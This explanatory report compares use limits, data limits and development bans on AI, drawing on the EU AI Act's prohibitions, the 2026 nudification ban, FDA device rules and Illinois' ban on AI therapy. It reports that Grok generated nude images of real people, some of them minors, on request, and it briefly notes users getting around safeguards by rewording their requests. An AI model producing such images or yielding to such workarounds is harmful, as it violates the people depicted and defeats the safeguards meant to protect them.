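# Three ways to limit AI: narrowing its uses, restricting personal data, and banning advanced systems

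## What a limit on AI can restrict

Most rules that governments, regulators and campaigners have tried or proposed for restricting artificial intelligence (AI) are of three kinds. A use limit allows an AI system only for certain purposes, settings or users, or forbids it for some of them. A data limit restricts the personal data (information that relates to an identifiable person) that developers may train a system on or that the system may read while it runs. A development ban forbids anyone to create a certain class of AI system, whatever its intended use.

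These rules apply to different people. A hospital, a recruitment agency and a schoolchild may all use the same underlying technology without ever dealing with the company that trained it. That company may have trained it on the writing of people who have never heard of any of them. A rule can apply to one of these parties and not the others, so it helps to know how the technology gets from one to the next.

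### From data to user

The most versatile AI products run on general-purpose models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into six stages, which overlap in practice:

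1. Data collection. Developers and data workers gather raw material, much of it from across the internet. They remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful content and private details.
2. Pre-training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a training program adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total arithmetic is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).
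3. Post-training. The developer refines the result for particular work, for instance by training it further on a smaller set of examples or by rewarding good answers.
4. System integration. The developer, or another company, joins one or more models to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter for harmful requests. GPT-5 is a model. ChatGPT is a system built around several models.
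5. Deployment. People start to use the product. Some developers keep the weights and let customers reach the model over the internet. Others publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download.
6. Updates. The company watches how the product performs and improves it.

Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Other companies can avoid that expense by building on an existing model. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines the parties involved by what they do. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a model into a system, and a deployer uses the finished system in its work.

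A data limit applies at the first stage, and again wherever post-training adds new examples. It can also apply much later, when a finished product processes a person's data. The AI Act distinguishes training data, which developers use to set the weights, from input data, which a running system uses to produce its output. A use limit applies at integration and deployment. It binds the company that sells a product for a given purpose, or the organisation that uses it for that purpose.

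A development ban applies before there is a product or a user. Pre-training is the obvious stage to restrict because it needs so many chips and so much money, but a ban that covered only pre-training would miss more of AI's progress now than it once would have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that, since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, rather than from size alone.

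### One product under three limits

Suppose a small software firm sells a chatbot called Shortlist, which employers put on their careers pages. Applicants upload a CV and answer the chatbot's questions. Shortlist then scores each applicant for the recruiter and books interviews with the highest scorers. The firm rents the underlying model from a large AI developer and has adjusted it using several years of past job applications from its customers' files.

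If a use limit banned AI from scoring job candidates, the firm would have to remove the score from Shortlist. Shortlist could keep answering questions about the job and booking interviews, using the same model. EU law instead classes such tools as high-risk, which means that companies may sell and use them if they meet certain duties. The category includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

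The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, draws fine distinctions within that category. A system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview is high-risk. One that schedules the interviews is used in the same setting but is exempt from the duties because it performs a narrow procedural task. One that helps candidates tailor their own CVs falls outside the category because the candidate, not the employer, controls it. All three could run on the same model. The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

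Much depends on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider declares in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the firm sold Shortlist as a booking assistant without mentioning scores, a recruiter could still ask it to rank the week's applicants, and a general-purpose model would very likely do so. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to bind the seller, the user or both.

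A data limit would still allow the score but restrict the use of old applications, which people sent in to get a job. Under the purpose limitation rule in EU and UK data protection law, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited makers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), most of them had reused candidates' data to train, test or maintain their tools, and in many cases they could not show that this was compatible with the original purpose. The companies had agreed to the audits, so the rest of the industry may well be no better. The audits excluded generative chatbots, so they would not have covered a product like Shortlist. The auditors found that one provider avoided the problem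 by giving each recruiter a separate version of the tool, trained only on that recruiter's own candidates.

The firm could do the same and still sell a product built on a model trained on strangers' résumés, because it doesn't control what data the large developer used. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés, and that the curators' face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million real faces. CommonPool is used to train models that process images, but companies often don't disclose their training data, so it is unclear which commercial products, if any, have drawn on it.

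Hong and colleagues trace how personal details end up in a model's training data. Somebody puts them on a website, a crawler copies the site into an archive, curators turn the archive into a table of links and captions, and a developer downloads the images and trains a model. The researchers argue for acting at the "root", meaning the dataset, rather than on each of the many models trained on it. That seems right for datasets nobody has released yet, but it is harder to see how it would help with CommonPool, which users had already downloaded about 2.2 million times.

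A data limit can also restrict what Shortlist reads when it processes an application. For example, a rule might let it open the CV an applicant uploads but forbid it to look up the applicant's social media.

A development ban would forbid models above some level of capability, without mentioning hiring. If the model that Shortlist runs on is above that level, the developer may not create it, and the firm loses the harmless booking function along with the score. If only the next model is above that level, the firm keeps using the current one and scores candidates as before.

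### Bans, moratoria, licences and safety duties

In everyday speech, "ban" covers much more than this. The EU's July 2026 amendment prohibiting AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent is a use limit, although it sounds like a development ban. EU lawmakers wrote in its preamble that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate and manipulate images. Providers may not market a system intended to make such intimate images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards, and nobody may use a system for that purpose. The demand for safeguards does affect how providers build their systems.

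A moratorium is a development ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The developer behind Shortlist would have to stop work until then. Under a licence, it would have to apply for permission, and an authority would decide case by case whether it may train or release the model. Under a safety duty, it would not need permission but would have to meet certain requirements along the way. The EU imposes a safety duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must notify the Commission, test the models by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

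These limits can turn into one another, so the details of a proposal matter more than its title. A licence is a ban if no model can pass the tests for it. A moratorium that lasts until "scientists agree" has no clear end if nobody has specified how to measure that agreement. A safety duty that requires developers to halt after a failed test is close to a licence.

### Specialised, general and superhuman systems

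Many proposals would ban some AI systems while allowing others, so they need terms for how broad and how capable a system is. A specialised system, also called narrow AI, does one task or a small family of tasks. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade this breadth from 0 to 5. They rate AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at 1, and Waymo's self-driving car at 2, because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets a 3 because it works across different domains. A system at 4 could operate in most areas of human thought, and one at 5 in all of them.

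Breadth is separate from skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also summarise a scale by Morris and colleagues (2024), which rates a system's skill by whether it outperforms 50%, 90%, 99% or all skilled adults. AlphaGo is near the top for skill and at the bottom for breadth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them at those tasks. A program that only plays Go is neither, even if it beats every human.

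A general-purpose model does not have to be AGI. The AI Act requires only "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission uses an amount of training compute as a rough indicator, though some models above that amount do not qualify and some below it do. AlphaFold 3 is hard to classify because it predicts the structures of biological molecules, which many people would call a specialised job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many different molecular problems. Shortlist is also hard to classify, because applicants see a product with one job, but the model inside it could equally well write poems or software.

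### Five questions to ask of any limit

1. Can the restricted thing be defined? If a law forbids Shortlist to score candidates, somebody has to say whether a list of "suggested interviews" is a score. If it forbids models that are too capable, somebody has to choose a measure of capability and a point on it.

2. Can a breach be detected? A recruiter sees the score on the screen. The applicant does not, and neither of them can see what the model learned from. In an international agreement the same question goes by the name of verification: how the parties check that the others are complying.

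3. Can people turn to a substitute? A recruiter who loses Shortlist might paste the CVs into an ordinary chatbot, and a developer who may not train a model in one country might train it in another. This is displacement, the shift of a forbidden activity to a tool, provider or country that the rule does not reach. Copying matters here too. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

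4. What benefit is lost? The ICO accepts that AI can help employers to deal with large numbers of applications quickly and consistently. A limit may remove that along with the harm, or only part of it, and the people who lose the benefit may not be the ones whom the limit protects.

5. Does the limit act before harm or after it? Workday, a company whose software many employers use, faces a lawsuit in California. The plaintiff, as Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reported, says that its screening tool kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. A federal judge has refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. If he wins, the remedy will come long after the rejections. A rule that acts earlier has to rest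 on thinner evidence, and the writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime. With open-weight models there is less room to wait, because nobody can recall them after release.

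## The EU's list of prohibited AI uses

The AI Act, which EU lawmakers adopted in 2024, is one of the broadest sets of limits on AI use in force. It sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose. The top tier, Article 5, is a list of prohibited practices. The high-risk category comes next and includes hiring tools such as Shortlist, credit scoring, and AI used as a safety part in products such as toys and medical devices. A third group, which includes chatbots and image generators, is subject to transparency rules. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on most other systems, such as spam filters.

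A provider can't choose its system's legal category through wording alone. In draft guidelines summarised by the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), the European Commission proposes to consider everything a provider publishes, including manuals, code examples and advertising. Terms of service that forbid high-risk uses would not keep a system out of the high-risk category if its advertising shows customers how to rank job applicants. A customer that adapts a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose may also legally become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

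### The eight original prohibitions

Article 5 began to apply on 2 February 2025. Its prohibitions bind both companies that offer the systems and those that use them, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The only exception is the last item below, which restricts only use.

1. Harmful manipulation. Nobody may sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if it causes significant harm or is likely to. The harm condition leaves ordinary advertising lawful.
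2. Exploiting vulnerability. The same condition applies to systems that take advantage of a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A talking toy that dares children to attempt dangerous stunts would be unlawful.
3. Social scoring. Organisations may not rate people over time on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A bank may still score borrowers on their repayments.
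4. Predicting crime from personality. Nobody may use AI to estimate a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.
5. Untargeted scraping of faces. Nobody may use AI to build or expand a face recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras, as the American company Clearview AI did. There are no exceptions, but the ban covers only databases for recognising people. CommonPool probably falls outside it because developers use it to train image models.
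6. Emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sensitive categorisation. Companies may not use people's faces or other bodily data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. They may label or filter datasets that they acquired lawfully, and the police have some further latitude.
8. Live biometric identification by the police in public places, with three exceptions.

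The fifth item is closer to a data limit than a use limit, since it restricts how a company gathers images. The eighth has the most elaborate conditions. Police may scan the faces of passers-by and match them against a watchlist in real time only when this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to locate a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must also have passed a law that permits it, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if permission is refused. Article 5 does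 not forbid searching recorded footage afterwards, which is a high-risk use with its own duties.

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the prohibitions. A security service could therefore use a system that the local police could not.

### The same software in two settings

Suppose a call centre has software that labels voices on phone calls as calm, bored or angry. Using it to rate staff breaks the law, but Article 5 does not forbid using it only on callers, to warn staff about angry customers. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give almost the same two examples. Using it on callers is still high-risk, and since August 2026 the call centre has had to tell them about it.

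The ban also protects job applicants, so Shortlist's makers could not add a video interview that scores candidates for nervousness. Exam software may track where students are looking but may not infer anxiety from their gaze.

The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. A therapeutic device qualifies, but general monitoring of employees for stress or burnout does not. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop could not use the exception to watch its cashiers for signs of theft. Software that detects a tired pilot or lorry driver does not need an exception, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

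An employee would find it hard to notice a breach. A call recording contains both voices, and whether the software labels the emotions in one or both may depend on a setting that only managers can see. Managers can also easily switch to analysing text, because the Commission's guidelines confine the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a typing rhythm. A manager who asks a chatbot who sounds unhappy in the team's written messages is therefore outside Article 5, although data protection law may still apply.

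Banning emotion recognition loses little if the technology doesn't work. EU lawmakers expressed serious concerns in the Act's preamble about the technology's scientific basis, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Given those concerns, it is slightly odd that the Act allows emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

### Grok and the 2026 amendment

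The Digital Omnibus on AI contained no new prohibitions when the Commission proposed it in November 2025. A few weeks later, users of Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social media platform X, began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Grok produced thousands of nude images, some of them of minors. Euronews (2026) puts the number of sexually explicit images in the millions, and reports that apps that make deepfake pornography have been downloaded 705 million times worldwide.

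Regulators already had some powers to respond. According to Paul Weiss, the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators, the ICO and Ofcom, opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexualised images such as Grok's. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that this law could apply to Grok because Grok was part of X, but not to a stand-alone "nudify" app. X announced restrictions, but BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, says they did not cover people who used Grok's built-in assistant.

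On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI nudity apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Spain proposed such a ban to the other governments. Their replies, in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), were mostly favourable. Belgium and Ireland supported the idea, though Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland objected that new prohibitions would slow an amendment that companies needed before August. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

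The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibitions to Article 5, both effective from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish images, invented people, virtual fitting rooms that expose no intimate parts, or edits that only brighten an existing picture. The second covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for lawful activities such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

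The same law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. A system already on sale by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. But if such a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and users have until August 2030 to comply.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

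A ban on apps *intended* to undress people would have missed Grok, which does many other things. The lawmakers therefore wrote two tests for providers. A system is unlawful if its intended purpose is to produce such material. It is also unlawful if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. None of the original eight prohibitions depends on the quality of a provider's safeguards.

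Take a company that offers a general image editor on its website. The ability to replace a coat with a swimsuit is close to the ability to remove both, so an editor without filters would almost certainly meet the first half of the second test. Its legality then depends on the safeguards. The preamble lists several that a provider might use:

- removing explicit images from the training data
- training the model to refuse
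- filtering prompts and finished images
- detecting abusive accounts
- giving people a way to report misuse

The safeguards must match the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate now may not be in two years. If users get around the safeguards by rewording their requests, the provider has to respond. Judging from published accounts, Grok as it worked in early January 2026 would very probably have failed this test.

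The law is less clear about how effective the safeguards must be. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the preamble also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither sets a numerical threshold. Even if only one abusive request in 10,000 succeeds, a service that receives a million such requests will produce 100 images.

Open-weight models are even harder to safeguard, because the provider can clean the training data before release but cannot filter prompts on a stranger's computer. The preamble allows for this by making corrective measures depend on how the provider distributes the system. Somebody who retrains a downloaded model to make nudes, and then sells it for that purpose, is plainly covered by the first test. The original developer's position depends on whether that retraining was a "significant technical modification".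 A user can often make such a change by adding a small file that somebody else has made. The Commission may settle the point in guidelines, but it is still consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers have had to comply since 2 December without final guidance.

Users may not use any AI system to make the forbidden material. But this ban applies only to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate, the teenager is therefore subject to criminal law and other national remedies, while the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the tool.

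### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A nudify app company with €2 million in annual turnover could be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter a profitable one.

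As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or any other decision under Article 5. The Grok investigations rest on other laws and concern events from before the new ban. The original prohibitions are almost two years old, but penalties became available only in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the Act, got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

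Three bodies now share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. A new case against Grok would therefore go to the AI Office, while one against a small nudify app built on someone else's model would go to a national authority.

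The AI Office has strong formal powers but a small staff. Under the European Union's amendment, its inspectors may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and demand access to the AI system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Members of the public can complain through an online form, and people who work with providers can report breaches through a secure channel. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

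The national authorities are further behind. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name them, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor in August. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the new ban. Belgium's digital minister replied that formally appointing several authorities took more legal work and that the government had set money aside. The Belgian parliament has yet to vote on the bill. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, are probably responsible for most of the dedicated nudify apps, which are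 the ban's clearest targets.

### Objections from rights groups and from business

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, opposed the 2026 amendment as a whole. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint paper with Amnesty International and others, objects first to what Article 5 leaves out. Police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, employers may cite "health and safety" to justify it, and EU companies may build prohibited systems for export. Defenders of the Act can answer that emotion recognition outside work and education is high-risk and so subject to duties. The amendment weakens that answer, because those duties don't start until December 2027, and a system that a police force already uses may have until August 2030 to comply.

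EDRi also argues that lawmakers rushed the new ban. Under Article 112 of the Act, the Commission already reviews the prohibited list every year and can propose additions. EDRi says lawmakers instead used an amendment meant for technical simplification and so skipped proper consultation, including with the people affected. It fears the ban could lead companies to filter too much, harming sex workers, sexual health information and consensual adult material. Lawmakers respond in the preamble that the spread of nudify apps had created an urgent need for an explicit prohibition, and that they limited it to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and saw the amendment as an opportunity to close it. The Article 112 route would probably have taken longer, because after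 a review the Commission must still draft a proposal and get it through Parliament and the Council. But moving quickly does seem to have had a drawback, since with more time the Commission could have finished its guidelines before the ban took effect.

EDRi and the amendment's supporters agree that the technical standards for the high-risk duties were late, but disagree about whether to delay the duties. EDRi would have kept the dates and given companies guidance and regulators more money. It points out that the exemption for systems already on sale gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline. Supporters reply that companies cannot show that they meet standards that do not yet exist. The law firm Cooley describes "genuine legal uncertainty" among businesses, and the lawmakers concede in the preamble that compliance had become more burdensome than they expected.

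The delay therefore partly addresses businesses' complaint about cost. Their other main complaint is vagueness. Paul Weiss argues that the new ban and the draft guidelines seem to push more liability onto technology companies and their investors, and a provider of general-purpose AI can't know in advance what a regulator will consider "reasonable". Lawmakers respond that the word protects companies because it requires only proportionate safeguards, not perfect ones. A fixed list of measures would be clearer but would soon be out of date.

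EDRi partly sides with business on this. It argues that a provider should not be liable merely because outsiders can "jailbreak" a general-purpose system, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Under the final text, a provider with adequate safeguards is not liable for every misuse, which is some of what EDRi asked for. But according to the preamble, providers should anticipate foreseeable ways around those safeguards, which include ordinary jailbreaks.

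### General-purpose models in a law about purposes

The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, when most commercial AI systems performed a single task. Rules based on intended purpose suit such systems well. A company that sells emotion recognition software to employers has declared what the software is for, and a regulator can check its marketing material. The developer of a general-purpose model may have declared only that it is a helpful assistant. If the model accepts audio, an employer can ask it to rate the mood in a recorded meeting. The employer then breaks the law, but it is much less clear that the developer does, and the only evidence may be a prompt on a manager's screen.

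Under the draft guidelines, a provider of a general-purpose system stays out of the high-risk category only if it excludes high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. This is a middle course between two simpler rules. Treating a general-purpose model as intended for everything it can do would make nearly every such model high-risk, and a bakery's menu-writing tool might have to run on a model that met the standards for police software. Counting only declared purposes would let a developer avoid responsibility by saying little about what its model is for. The new ban on intimate images goes further than the guidelines and makes the provider responsible for what its system foreseeably does, even if its materials exclude that use.

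During the negotiations, lawmakers also added duties that apply regardless of a model's purpose. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models also have safety duties, which address large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

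Only the Commission enforces them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It has acted faster on them than on Article 5. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. Those requests would not uncover an employer who uses a general-purpose assistant to monitor the moods of staff. A national authority would have to find that out itself, most likely through an employee's complaint.

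## Medical AI approved for one purpose, and bans on AI therapy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical equipment, also starts from a product's intended purpose and authorises each AI device for a stated use. Illinois has gone further with therapy. Since August 2025, it has banned companies from offering AI as a therapist, however good the evidence for a particular product.

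### How the FDA authorises an AI device

Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect how the body works. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its advisers, explains that the agency can infer the maker's intention from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. An app that teaches breathing exercises to busy people would probably fall outside the FDA's control, but an app that offers the same exercises as a treatment for panic disorder would be a device. The FDA also chooses not to regulate some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious.

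A company that wants to sell a riskier device needs the FDA's permission first. There are three routes:

- Premarket notification, known as 510(k), is for devices of low to moderate risk. The company shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already lawfully on sale.
- De Novo classification is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no such predecessor.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without leaning on an older product.

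Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of AI products in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three-quarters are for radiology, and none uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

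Each authorisation covers a stated use, and usually particular patients and conditions. A company authorised to sell software that finds tumours on mammograms is not allowed to advertise it for lung scans. A doctor who tried it on a lung scan would generally not break FDA rules, because the agency does not regulate how doctors practise.

The evidence behind an authorisation varies widely. A 510(k) device usually needs no new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from a planned start. Three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, illness or return visits to hospital.

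The other devices may still have been tested. The FDA's public summaries omit most of what a company may submit, and a company can show that software measures a tumour correctly without following any patients. But a hospital that buys such software will seldom find public evidence that patients do better with it.

The FDA requires stronger evidence for products that treat psychiatric conditions, because many patients in psychiatric trials improve on a placebo. Companies typically have to run a randomised trial in which the control group gets a sham app, or another active product, that resembles the real one except for the therapeutic part.

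### Updates, and models that somebody else controls

Software keeps changing after it goes on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application, which would be slow and expensive for a product retrained every few months. The company can instead ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan must describe each change, explain how the company will test it, and assess the risks.

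The agency's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. If the new version is 20% faster and just as accurate, the maker can release it without asking the agency. If the maker then wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply again, because the plan did not include that change. Any change made under such a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

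Such a plan would be harder to write for a therapy app built on another company's chatbot model, because the model's developer can update it at any time and the app maker may not know what changed. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that addresses this problem. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, whoever made the underlying model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA information for device makers to cite. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the device is monitored more closely afterwards.

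The paper does not settle which generative AI products count as devices. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

The MASAI trial gives some of the best evidence of what a specialised medical AI system can do. It took place within Sweden's national breast screening programme, so it doesn't show how well the FDA chooses devices. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, a commercial AI system scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University explains that the system also marked suspicious areas for the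 radiologists.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to this method or to standard reading by two radiologists. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses, which found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that screening detected 29% more cancers without more false alarms. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer in each group got a correct all-clear.

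Some tumours would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers does not always benefit patients. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others are new and fast-growing. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

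Several headlines described this as a 12% reduction. The figure is correct, but the difference is about 11 women between two groups of roughly 53,000 each, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, and they found that it was no worse. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive, and 21% fewer large ones. It will take much longer to learn whether fewer women die with AI-supported reading.

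The main benefit is saving radiologists' time, which is scarce. The trial could measure both the time saved and the safety of the change because the task is narrow. Doctors usually know within about two years whether a woman had cancer, so researchers can count the mistakes.

### What Illinois forbids

Conversations about depression are harder to mark as right or wrong, and Illinois lawmakers decided that only people should conduct therapy. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. Its definition of therapy covers any service that aims to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.

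Licensed therapists may still use AI for office work such as scheduling, reminders and billing. They may also use it to keep records, write up therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find services to refer clients to. If the software records or transcribes a session, the therapist must first explain its purpose in writing and get the client's consent. Ticking a box to accept general terms of use does not count as consent. The therapist stays responsible for everything the software produces.

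A therapist may not let AI:

- talk with clients therapeutically
- make therapeutic decisions on its own
- produce treatment plans that the therapist does not review and approve
- detect emotions or mental states

The last item is stricter than the AI Act, whose ban on emotion recognition has a medical exception.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Meditation apps such as Calm are still legal, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). The Act's definition of a licensed professional oddly leaves out physicians, so a literal reading would bar psychiatrists from offering therapy in Illinois, which lawmakers surely did not intend.

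When the governor signed the law, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) gave two main reasons for it: to protect patients, including children, from unqualified AI products, and to protect the jobs of the state's thousands of mental health workers. The second reason may help to explain why the Act has no exemption for products with strong trial results or FDA authorisation. Lawmakers could have included one if patient safety were the only concern.

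### Enforcement by complaint

The regulator can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not specify whether a violation is one advertisement, one user or one conversation. The maximum fine for a company with 500 users in Illinois might therefore be $10,000 if a single advertisement is the violation, or $5 million if each user counts as one.

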